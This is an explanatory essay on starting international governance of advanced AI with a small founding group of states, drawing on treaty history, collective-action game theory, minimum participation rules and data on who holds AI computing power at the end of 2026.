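# Starting the governance of advanced AI with a few states: how to choose the first members and what narrow membership costs in legitimacy

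## The proposal to begin with a few states, and where it comes from

Governments could negotiate international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) among all states at once, as the United Nations usually does, or a few governments could write the rules first and let others join later. Scholars and policy designers who favour the second approach for the most capable AI systems usually want to begin with the states, and perhaps the firms, that can build them. Those that write the rules and accept them first are the founding group. The idea grew out of trade and climate diplomacy, where talks among well over a hundred governments had stalled or produced weak agreements, and was later applied to AI.

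Academic work on the subject uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the most advanced AI that such rules might have to cover. Katja Grace and co-authors defined it in 2018 as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that outdoes people at mathematics but cannot rewire a house would not qualify.

The question is practical well before that point. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, observes that a few private companies already decide what frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) will look like, how fast it will come and with which safeguards. States still hold strong powers over those companies and over the markets and inputs they need, so a few governments acting together could influence most of the decisions that matter, as long as the companies are based in few countries.

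### What a treaty asks of a state, and why numbers slow it down

A state takes on a treaty in stages. A government signs to show that it intends to join, but in most cases signing does not bind the state to the treaty's terms. Ratification is the formal consent that binds the state, and it usually follows a vote in parliament. In the United States, a treaty in the full constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. After ratifying, a state has to comply by passing laws, filing reports and admitting inspectors.

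The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). The United States signed it but never ratified it. Many of the states that did ratify it had missed their targets by 2009, as the journalist Moisés Naím complained in *Minilateralism* (2009), an essay for the magazine *Foreign Policy*.

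Negotiations take longer with more parties. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of tariff negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a tariff cut of 26 per cent. In the Uruguay Round, which opened in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. The number of parties grew less than sevenfold, while the time grew more than elevenfold. Part of the reason may be that the number of pairs of governments that might have something to settle grows faster than the number of governments. Nineteen governments form 171 pairs, and 125 form 7,750.

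The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two rounds were forty years apart and differed in more than their membership. Stewart Patrick (2015) points out in *The New "New Multilateralism"*, an article on the spread of informal coalitions, that early trade talks dealt with tariffs and subsidies, while later negotiators bargained over health and safety standards, investment and other domestic rules. The Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property. This harder agenda must account for some of the round's extra 83 months, but we can't tell how much from two data points.

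A better reason to expect trouble with AI in particular comes from Cihon and colleagues, who draw on earlier legal scholarship. They say states struggle to agree on central rules for a new technology when a few states have a much larger stake in it than the rest, or when some parties, including private industry, know far more about it than others. Both conditions hold for AI. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, most developing countries have no frontier AI and depend on the United States or China for the technology, and many care more about getting access to it than about writing separate rules. A negotiation open to everyone would therefore include a few owners of the technology and many would-be customers. While they talked, the leading companies and states could settle matters in practice by going ahead without an agreement.

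### Breadth and depth

A large membership also affects what the parties can agree to. The breadth of an agreement is how many states join it, and its depth is how demanding its obligations are. Cihon and colleagues regard the trade-off between the two as common to all multilateral agreements. If the other parties insist on including a particular state, they have to drop the clause it finds least acceptable, usually for everyone.

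Their example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Governments wanted the United States to join but expected the Senate to reject a treaty with binding targets, so they chose a structure called pledge and review. Each state sets its own target, the parties review one another's progress, and there are few legal duties. An American president could accept such an agreement without asking the Senate, and every other party got the same loose terms.

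Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, reaches a similar view in a different way. Negotiators had forcefully rejected pledge and review when it appeared in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. She attributes its later acceptance in good part to the limits that American domestic politics put on any deal.

The US participation that the negotiators secured did not last. Luke Kemp warned in *US-proofing the Paris Climate Agreement* that a later president or a hostile Congress could easily reverse an entry made on the president's authority alone. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and gave notice of a second withdrawal in January 2025. Every country's obligations stayed shallow throughout. Nobody can observe whether a stricter agreement without the United States would have cut emissions more, and other large emitters might have stayed out of it too.

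The trade-off between broad membership and strict rules is hardest when an institution is founded. Institutions can add members or tighten their rules later, and Cihon and colleagues note that the successful regimes for trade and for the ozone layer did both. A designer must therefore choose whether to start with many members and weak rules and try to tighten the rules, or start with a few members and strict rules and try to add more members.

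Founders have a selfish reason to prefer the second. Patrick, citing work by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, writes that a coalition that grows gradually is more likely to keep its original mandate. Countries that join late get rules they had no part in writing. For example, in 2003 the United States and a handful of like-minded countries set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement for intercepting shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join if they endorsed the norms and priorities that the first group had set.

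Early choices also spread from one agreement to the next. The Kyoto Protocol took its approach of setting targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which had taken it from a convention on air pollution. Most countries still frame their Paris pledges that way. If AI rules spread the same way, the first few members will shape later agreements as well as their own.

### The magic number

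Minilateralism is cooperation among the smallest group of states thought able to solve a problem. According to Patrick, the political economist Miles Kahler coined the word in 1992 and Naím popularised it. Naím wanted governments to stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree, and instead to invite the smallest number needed to have the largest possible impact on a given problem. He called this the "magic number" and proposed several for different problems.

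| Problem | Countries | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 20 | Members of the G20, with 85 per cent of the world economy |
| Climate change | About 20 | The largest polluters, with 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions |
| Nuclear proliferation | 21 | Recognised and de facto nuclear states, plus several other concerned powers |
| African poverty | About 12 | The major donors and the sub-Saharan countries most in need |
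| HIV/AIDS | 19 | Countries with nearly two thirds of AIDS-related deaths |

Naím's instruction to seek the smallest group with the largest impact is incomplete, because adding a country nearly always adds some impact. A designer has to fix either the size or the impact first. For emissions, one could set a target of 75 per cent of the total and add countries, starting with the largest polluter, until the group reaches it. A target of 90 per cent would require more countries, and Naím doesn't explain in his essay why 75 per cent should be enough.

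The numbers also use different criteria for which states to include. The climate figure counts the states that cause the problem. The HIV figure counts the places where people die of it, which may leave out the countries that make or pay for the drugs. The nuclear figure includes states that are merely concerned about the issue. The choice of criterion would matter a great deal for AI, because the countries that build the systems, those that supply the chips and those that will be harmed overlap only partly.

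Naím's case rests mostly on the failures of large groups. He could find no big global trade deal after 1994 and no significant non-proliferation agreement after 1995. Large groups have since produced the Paris Agreement, though with shallower commitments. But the failure of large groups does not prove that small ones succeed, as Patrick pointed out six years later. He thought the turn to informal coalitions was good on balance because they are fast and flexible, but he found little concrete evidence that they deliver more than formal organisations do. He also warned that states may shop around for whichever forum suits them, that accountability may weaken, and that a benefit meant for everybody may end up going only to members.

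Naím foresaw that the countries left out would call his approach undemocratic. He answered that any country willing to follow the original group's rules could join. This addresses the complaint about membership but does little for countries that object to who wrote the rules.

The remaining defence is that results can justify a less fair process. In Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013), supporters hold that on something as important as climate change, an undemocratic deal is better than none. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a reply published on an international law blog within days of Naím's essay, objected instead that Naím and his critics were arguing about effectiveness and had said almost nothing about norms and legality.

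### Critical mass governance

Naím wrote a magazine essay of about two pages. Kemp developed a fuller theory in *Critical Mass Governance*, his 2016 doctoral thesis at the Australian National University. The thesis starts from the fact that American domestic institutions make it nearly impossible for the United States to ratify most environmental treaties, a difficulty that later led to his warning about Paris. Kemp calls this a "ratification straitjacket" and asks how to get the United States in regardless and how to govern well without it.

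A critical mass is the smallest set of participants whose cooperation is enough to make an agreement work or draw in the rest. Each of Kemp's questions leads to a strategy for assembling one. Inclusive critical mass governance designs the agreement so that the reluctant great power can join. For the United States, that means splitting the subject into pieces, which suits American preferences, and using presidential-executive agreements, which a president can accept without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Exclusive critical mass governance designs the agreement to work without that power. The designer bypasses American ratification, recruits as many other states as possible, and works with willing American actors below the federal level.

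The argument for the exclusive form depends on what Kemp calls feedbacks. A small group of progressive actors changes the political, social and economic conditions that outsiders face, so that cooperation grows over time. For example, if the members of a climate agreement buy so many wind turbines that the price falls, countries outside the agreement will buy turbines too, without having promised anything. Kemp concludes that where such feedbacks exist, a critical mass of progressive action matters more than bringing in the United States.

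Without these feedbacks, the exclusive form loses most of its support, so whether they would occur is the main question in applying the theory to AI. An emission cut does some good even if other states stay out, but a safety rule for a dangerous technology may do very little if the most capable developer stays out. Kemp built his theory on environmental cases, mainly the UN climate convention and the UN Environment Programme, so it can't show whether rules for AI would produce feedbacks at all.

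The terms "minilateral", "plurilateral" and "critical mass" are easy to confuse. A minilateral group is one with few members. "Plurilateral" is a trade term for an agreement among some members of a larger body that binds only those who accept it, such as the WTO's agreement on government procurement. Kemp uses the word more loosely than trade lawyers do, describing both of his strategies as forms of plurilateralism. A group has critical mass when its members are enough to make the agreement effective. A minilateral climate pact among five small countries with trivial emissions would not have it. A group may also need many members to reach critical mass. An agreement on Kemp's exclusive model might have a hundred, since its large membership is meant to compensate for the absence of a great power.

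### The move to AI

Kemp himself applied the theory to AI governance. In February 2020 he, Peter Cihon and Matthijs Maas published their conference paper on whether the international governance of AI should be centralised. A current example at the time was the international panel on AI that Canada and France had proposed in 2018. The United States had blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and negotiations had moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market democracies.

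Cihon and colleagues asked about institutions, and only indirectly about membership. One central body would have more political power and cost less to take part in, which matters to poorer states that cannot send experts to a dozen forums. It would also be slow to build and hard to change once built. The dilemma of breadth and depth would be acute for such a body, and they expect that it will probably have to either restrict its membership or weaken its rules. The leading AI states are unlikely to join a strict regime, given their record on landmines and cyberwarfare.

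The paper presents critical mass there as a possible solution that "may be able to deliver the best of both worlds", but gives little support for this. Its one worked application, taken from earlier proposals on military AI, splits the subject into separate treaties on testing standards for autonomous weapons, liability, and limits on the weapons' use, so that powerful states might ratify at least some of them. This is close to Kemp's inclusive form. The paper never argues that the states nearest to HLMI should write the rules for it first. It discusses HLMI as one of several high-risk subjects that a central body could take on, and as one that international law does not clearly cover.

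In *Fragmentation and the Future*, the journal article that followed in December, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) apply the same trade-offs to the potential development of HLMI. They again list the difficulty of combining deep rules with adequate participation among the arguments against a central body. They make two cautious recommendations. The first is that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could do good, but locking in a bad structure might be worse than having no central body. The second is that, since fragmentation would probably persist for the time being, somebody should monitor whether the separate institutions organise themselves or fall short. Neither recommendation calls for a small founding group, so later writers who want one need their own arguments.

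The forecast of fragmentation has held up well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* identifies 2025 as the year when participants in the debate gave up on coherence across borders and turned to living with divergent rules. Maas meanwhile developed the work into a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, the book warns that many approaches will prove too static for the changes under way in AI, international law and politics. *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of the book, mainly objects that Maas often writes of what "we" should do about AI, when "we" covers states, international institutions and companies with very different powers.

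Anyone who proposes to start with a few states has to say which ones. That takes several decisions, which are best made in this order because each depends on the ones before it.

1. What is the agreement for? A group that shares safety research needs other members than one that means to stop anybody from building a dangerous system.
2. How many members does that purpose need? Theories of collective action give formal reasons why small groups can cooperate where large ones fail, but the number that suffices varies with the purpose.
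3. Who can actually build the systems, and for how long will the list stay short? The answer turns partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and from one another and can't fully write down.
4. Who comes first? This is Kemp's choice between the inclusive and the exclusive form, with the added complication that firms may have to be members.
5. How do the others get in, in what order, and what would make them want to?
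6. What does the narrow start cost in legitimacy, both in the group's right to make rules and in the belief of those affected that it has that right, and how much of the loss can the founders repair?

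## How few members each purpose needs

A founding group must meet two conditions. Its members must gain enough from cooperating to continue while other states do nothing, and the group must include enough of the relevant states to achieve its purpose. Two or three states can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Economists have mainly studied the first, using models of pollution treaties. For a dangerous technology, the second is usually harder to meet, because a single careless outsider may be able to cause the disaster the members agreed to prevent.

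### Why small groups can hold together

The economist Mancur Olson made the case for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some benefits reach everyone once anyone provides them. If one country cuts its emissions, its neighbours breathe cleaner air without making cuts themselves, so each country would like the others to do the cutting. Economists call this free-riding. It can also happen with AI safety research, because a developer that pays for the research can't keep all the benefit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, lists free-riding on other people's safety investment among the obstacles to cooperation.

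Olson thought that group size decides how much damage free-riding does. The political science study *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* summarises his three types of group. In a privileged group, one actor gains so much from a shared benefit that it will provide it alone, so nobody needs a treaty. In an intermediate group, several actors must contribute, but there are few enough that each one's choice affects what the others do. In a latent group, each actor is so small that it can stop contributing without consequence, so all of them stop. An agreement with no outside enforcer has its best chance in a small intermediate group.

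Thomas Schelling later called this minimum k, the smallest number of cooperators who gain even if everyone else free-rides. Suppose, for illustration, that each member gives up 2.5 units of benefit to provide 1 unit to every state, member or not. With m members, each member nets m − 2.5 and each outsider gets m. Two members would each lose 0.5 and three would each gain 0.5, so k = 3.

A group of three is also stable. If one member leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they quit, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth state stays out because it gets 3 outside and would get only 1.5 inside. If it did join, any of the four could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 3 by leaving, because the remaining three would still benefit from carrying on. The threat to quit therefore works only with exactly three members, when the remaining two would want to carry it out.

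The more states there are, the smaller the share of the possible gains that a stable group of three achieves. If all states in a world of four cooperated, they would net 6 in total, and the group of three produces 4.5, or 75 per cent of that. The share falls to 30 per cent with ten states and 3 per cent with a hundred.

The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found the same pattern with two fuller models. He assumed that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the first model, all countries are alike, and the members choose their emission cuts first, maximising their joint gain and knowing how outsiders will respond. In the second, countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only in ways that the group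 would not want to renegotiate when the time came. In both models, when many countries share the resource, a treaty can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

Barrett's result is about how much a treaty achieves, and a self-enforcing treaty can have many members if it achieves little. In the worked example, if the cost of effort rises from 2.5 to 5.5, k rises to 6, so six states could form a stable group, but each would still net only 0.5.

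Some of these assumptions fit AI poorly. States differ widely, and one with most of the world's computing capacity might gain enough from its own safety work to pay for it alone. The models also assume that members can't keep the benefit from outsiders. When members can exclude outsiders, as in a trade club, outsiders have a reason to join.

Some evidence suggests that this last assumption matters. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares emissions in countries with treaty commitments to those in a weighted mix of other countries with similar earlier trends. It finds no statistically distinguishable effect for Kyoto or for the first seven years of Paris. Under both treaties, the only punishment for defecting is that the treaty may fail, which hurts everyone. The same method shows a sharp fall in emissions under the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which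 limits refrigerant gases called hydrofluorocarbons. The amendment belongs to an ozone regime that can withhold benefits from states that stay out. This contrast supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because hydrofluorocarbons are a small part of total emissions and may be easier to cut. Also, since nearly every state had made a Paris pledge, the Paris comparison was between strict and weak pledges and would miss any effect common to both.

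### When one outsider can cause the catastrophe

In Schelling's model, every extra contribution does some good, but in a weakest-link problem the least careful of the capable actors determines the outcome for everyone, so members' care may make little difference.

Let N be the number of states able to build a dangerous system, m the number of them in the group, and p the chance that any one outsider causes a catastrophe in a given year. If members cause none, the probability of a year without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^(N − m), so the yearly risk from outsiders is 1 − (1 − p)^(N − m). The table uses illustrative values of N = 6 and p = 2 per cent.

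| Members | Outsiders | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11.4% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 7.8% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.0% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each new member takes about two percentage points off the yearly risk, so a partial group does some good. But if each outsider is much more dangerous, with p at 50 per cent, the first two members would lower the yearly risk only from 98 to 94 per cent, while the last two would lower it from 75 per cent to zero. How close to complete the membership must be depends heavily on p, and nobody has a reliable estimate of p for advanced AI.

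The formula leaves out accidents by the members themselves. If each member still had a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the combined yearly risk would be 3.0 per cent with all six states in the group and 5.9 per cent with four in the group and two outside. Admitting a state reduces the risk only as far as the rules make that state safer.

It also treats outsiders' accidents as independent, but developers who copy one another's methods may share a flaw. In the extreme case, either every outsider has the accident or none does. The yearly risk then stays at 2 per cent whether one outsider remains or six, and only admitting the last one would reduce it.

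*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve their own successors, uses a two-player game to analyze the incentives to build them. Its cases follow if building such a system brings the builder 1 and causes both players an expected loss of r. When the losses from two builders add up and r is 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, each ends up with −1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had built. When the losses don't add up and r is 3/2, a player who builds alone gets −1/2 and would do better to hold back. But a player who expects the other to build gets −1/2 by building too and −3/2 by holding back. This is a stag hunt, in which each side holds back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

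When risks overlap, therefore, one outsider who builds can remove the founding members' reason to hold back. But once every builder is in the group, none of them gains by leaving.

The third omission is that outsiders may speed up when members slow down. Suppose that two of the six builders accept limits, customers and researchers move to the other four, and the yearly risk from each of those four rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The combined risk from the four outsiders is then 11.5 per cent, slightly more than the 11.4 per cent with no agreement. Outsiders could also slow down. If they had been cutting corners only to keep up, and the risk from each fell to 1.5 per cent, the combined risk would be 5.9 per cent. A designer needs to judge which reaction is more likely before deciding that a small group is better than no agreement.

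### Four purposes and their numbers

A founding group for AI might warn its members of incidents, set shared testing standards, cap dangerous training or develop advanced systems jointly. These purposes need very different numbers of members.

| Purpose | Members needed | What outsiders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Two | Have incidents that members don't hear about |
| Shared testing standards | States with most of the market | Allow the sale of untested systems at home |
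| Cap on dangerous training | Every capable builder | Train past the limit |
| Joint development | Two to build a system, every capable builder to end the race | Run a rival project |

Incident warnings are the easiest case. Suppose each state sends one warning a year, losing 0.3 by sending it and gaining 1 from each warning it receives. Two states that warn each other would each net 0.7. If members share warnings only among themselves, a third state would net 0 outside the group and 1.7 inside, so it would want to join, and the first two would gain from admitting it. The group can therefore start with two members and grow without much difficulty. The first two should be states that could harm each other through their AI systems or through their reactions to an accident.

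A warning can harm its sender more than this if it reveals a secret. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that cyber weapons are useful almost entirely because they are secret. A government might keep quiet about an accident in a military system because a warning would expose what the system can do. If the harm from sending a warning is 1.2 instead of 0.3, two states no longer gain from exchanging warnings, but three still do.

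Shared testing standards need more members, mostly for commercial reasons, since a standard with few followers burdens the firms that have to meet it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models handle strategic dilemmas, classes standard-setting as a coordination game, in which the parties mainly want to make the same choice. States may disagree about whose standard to use, but they have little reason to cheat once they have chosen one.

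An example with invented numbers shows why the group needs most of the market but not most of the world's states. Suppose a developer could earn 100 worldwide from a model that has passed the members' tests. An untested version would earn 20 per cent more in countries that allow it, because it would be ready sooner, but maintaining a second version costs 8. If members make up 30 per cent of the market, the second version brings in an extra 14, so it is worth maintaining. At 60 per cent it brings in an extra 8 and breaks even. Above that, the developer earns more by selling the tested version everywhere. Outsiders then get tested systems without having agreed to anything, and Kemp's exclusive strategy depends on this sort of feedback.

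Aviation has worked somewhat like this. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, the United States influences safety standards worldwide by refusing flights from airlines that don't meet its own. They think national standards for AI could likewise start in a few countries and spread as governments harmonise them. They expect this to work better for the use of AI than for its development. Failing to protect privacy mainly harms a country's own citizens, but a country that skips safety tests to win a military race endangers others. Market pressure also has little effect on a defence laboratory that doesn't sell anything.

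A cap on dangerous training is the hardest case, because a cap meant to rule out a catastrophe needs every capable builder. Reaching Schelling's k is not enough. Three of six builders might all gain from holding back, and their agreement might be stable, while the other three trained whatever they liked. At the illustrative risk of 2 per cent each, those three would still create a 5.9 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe.

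*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building the enforcement of AI rules into chips, models the bargain as one between two major states or blocs. If both cooperate, they keep roughly the present balance of power and avoid the major risks, whereas racing exposes both to a significant risk of catastrophe. An agreement can still break down when one side expects to gain a lead by defecting. The model explains why two rivals might accept a cap, but it assumes that the race is mainly between them, so it can't show whether their agreement would be enough. A third builder outside the agreement could leave both worse off for complying.

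The historical record is also discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones. The United States left the treaty against missile defences once they began to look workable.

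The members of a cap can reduce the required number in two ways. One is to keep N from growing. If they control an essential input, such as the most advanced chips, they can deny it to states that are not yet capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a club of this kind, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and note that it needs less intrusive inspection than a cap because its members mainly watch what crosses borders. But the club does not limit what its members build, so it makes them no safer.

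The other way to lower N is to make the cap temporary, because a builder then counts towards N only if it could cross the limit before the cap expires. If the nearest outsider is two years behind, the leaders can agree to a one-year cap without it, but they would need it for a permanent cap. This works only if the leaders know how far ahead they are.

Joint development has two possible aims, which require different numbers of members. If the aim is to build a system together, the group needs only enough members to supply the money, chips and researchers. Suppose that a project costs 12 and is worth 5 to each participant, and that the participants can keep its results to themselves. Two states splitting the cost would each pay 6 and lose 1, while three would each pay 4 and gain 1. Joint work takes at least two states, but a state rich enough to gain from paying for the whole project could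 build the system alone.

Ending the race requires every capable builder to put its most advanced work into the common project. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this an international monopoly and trace it to 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy. They say a pooled project might pull so far ahead that others would not try to compete, in which case it could leave some builders out. Counting on that seems risky, because a rival that feared being left behind for good might work faster and take less care, as in the example where each outsider's risk rose to 3 per cent.

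Because the four purposes need such different numbers of members, a single treaty covering all of them would need every capable builder to join before it could do even the easy things. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommended dividing the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, partly because he doubted that states would find strong trade penalties for a single treaty credible or legitimate. The same approach would let two states start exchanging warnings while they and others negotiated over a cap. But governments may sign the easy agreements and claim to have dealt with the problem.

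### Minimum participation rules

Once designers know how many members are needed, they can write a minimum participation rule into the treaty. The rule keeps the treaty from taking effect until a stated number or share of states has joined. In the example where k is 3, a state that acted alone would lose 1.5. If the treaty takes effect only after three ratifications, the first state to ratify does not risk that loss, because it does not have to contribute until two others have joined.

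Governments often can't tell who else is willing to cooperate, which makes them hesitate. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that minimum participation rules address this problem and make it easier for states to ratify. It classes the rules as "provision-point mechanisms", a term from the economics of public goods. A familiar example is a fundraising campaign that collects pledges only if they reach a target.

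A threshold above k might also make the group larger. Suppose ten states set the threshold at six. Each of the six members would net 3.5, and any one of them could stop the treaty by refusing to ratify, so all six have a reason to go ahead. The other four would get 6 each, compared with 3 if only three states cooperated. This helps explain why governments with an incentive to free-ride accept such rules at all, the question Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) set out to answer in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*. Even a state that plans to stay out may prefer a high threshold, because it then benefits from more states' cooperation without contributing.

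This argument has two weaknesses. First, if the sixth state refuses, the other five would still gain 2.5 each by going ahead, so they may lower the threshold, and the sixth state may expect them to. Second, the rule usually governs only how a treaty begins. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because withdrawals have taken its membership below the threshold, unless the treaty says otherwise.

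People may also refuse an arrangement that would benefit them because it lets others avoid contributing. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested minimum participation rules in a laboratory game where players first voted on the threshold. The results suggest that fairness concerns can block an agreement whose threshold leaves room for free-riders. Governments may behave differently from laboratory players, but they do object when competitors gain from their restraint. The United States gave Kyoto's narrow membership as one of its main reasons for not ratifying.

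The threshold can be based on members' contributions as well as their number, a distinction that matters when countries differ in size (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014, *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*). The Kyoto Protocol used both. It needed 55 ratifications, which had to include industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Some labour conventions count only ratifications from listed states, and maritime conventions may require some of those states to have merchant fleets of a certain tonnage, according to *Final provisions of Conventions > Entry into force*, a guide from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO).

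For AI, the number of states that have ratified a treaty would be a poor test of when it should take effect. If a cap on training required any twenty ratifications, twenty countries without advanced AI could bring it into force, and it would limit nobody. A treaty on testing standards could instead require ratification by states that make up a set share of the market. A treaty on training could require states with a set share of advanced computing capacity, or named states that build advanced AI. An agreement to exchange warnings needs only the consent of the first two states.

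A demanding threshold gives bargaining power to any state whose participation is needed to meet it. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, the remaining countries could not reach 55 per cent without Russia. The problem is worse when a treaty requires every state on a list. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists it as not in force, thirty years after it opened for signature.

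The designers of a training cap would face the same difficulty. If the cap can take effect without ratification by every state able to build advanced AI, it may fail to prevent a catastrophe, but requiring all of them to ratify would let any one of them block the cap. The designers could let the states that ratify first apply the cap provisionally for a fixed period, which would limit what those states lose if the last one never joins.

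## Which states and firms can build advanced systems, and for how long

A cap on dangerous training has to include every capable builder, so its designers have to know who the builders are. At the end of 2026, companies in the United States build the most capable models, companies in China follow some months behind, and nobody else is close. Most proposals for a small founding group assume that there are very few builders, which is right for these models but not for models as good as the best of a year earlier, because anyone can download one.

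Nobody has built HLMI yet, so nobody can list the states able to build it. The developers of today's frontier models are a good stand-in if HLMI comes from present methods and more computing power, but a poor one if it comes from a new idea that a small team could try on a small budget.

### Who has the computing power

Training an advanced model takes a very large number of specialised chips. Analysts measure computing power, or compute, in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

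The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. Germany, Japan and France used to be strong in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that they were marginal in AI by May 2025.

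Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by then, roughly a third of all the chips in the country, although the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would put China's total near 2 million, about a tenth of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for the world. Smuggling probably explains part of the difference between the two shares. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow and Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out, so counting only the chips in China would understate what Chinese developers can use.

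Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated among firms. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But owners and developers are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Google rents many of its own to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute developers were using in December 2025.

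| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, about a third of the world total. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that all five companies are American partly because it started with the industry it knew best. Still, the largest Chinese developers would be unlikely to rank near the top if they were included. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

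The cost of staying at the frontier rises quickly. The compute used to train the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and by 2025 the leading systems had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, three times what it spent the year before. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower that already knew which experiments would work could avoid much of the leader's spending.

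China's own hardware is further behind than its models are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest AI data centre in the world was about that size in August 2024. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. Its records show that Colossus 1, the data centre SpaceXAI built in Tennessee, had 200,000 by February 2025. By this measure, Horinger is a little over two years behind now and will be about three years behind in early 2028. It is only one site, though, and Chinese developers also train on Nvidia chips elsewhere.

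### The leading developers at the end of 2026

The three leading American developers all released new flagship models in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited scorecard. By the 26th, Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the two companies level on model quality. The lead can change within weeks, and a list of leading firms would have needed several corrections in 2026. A list of leading states would not have changed, because so far the lead has passed only between American companies.

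In China, the main developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). They have released many of their best models with open weights, meaning anyone can download a model's parameters and run or modify it. But Alibaba's newest model, Qwen4-Max, is available only through its own service.

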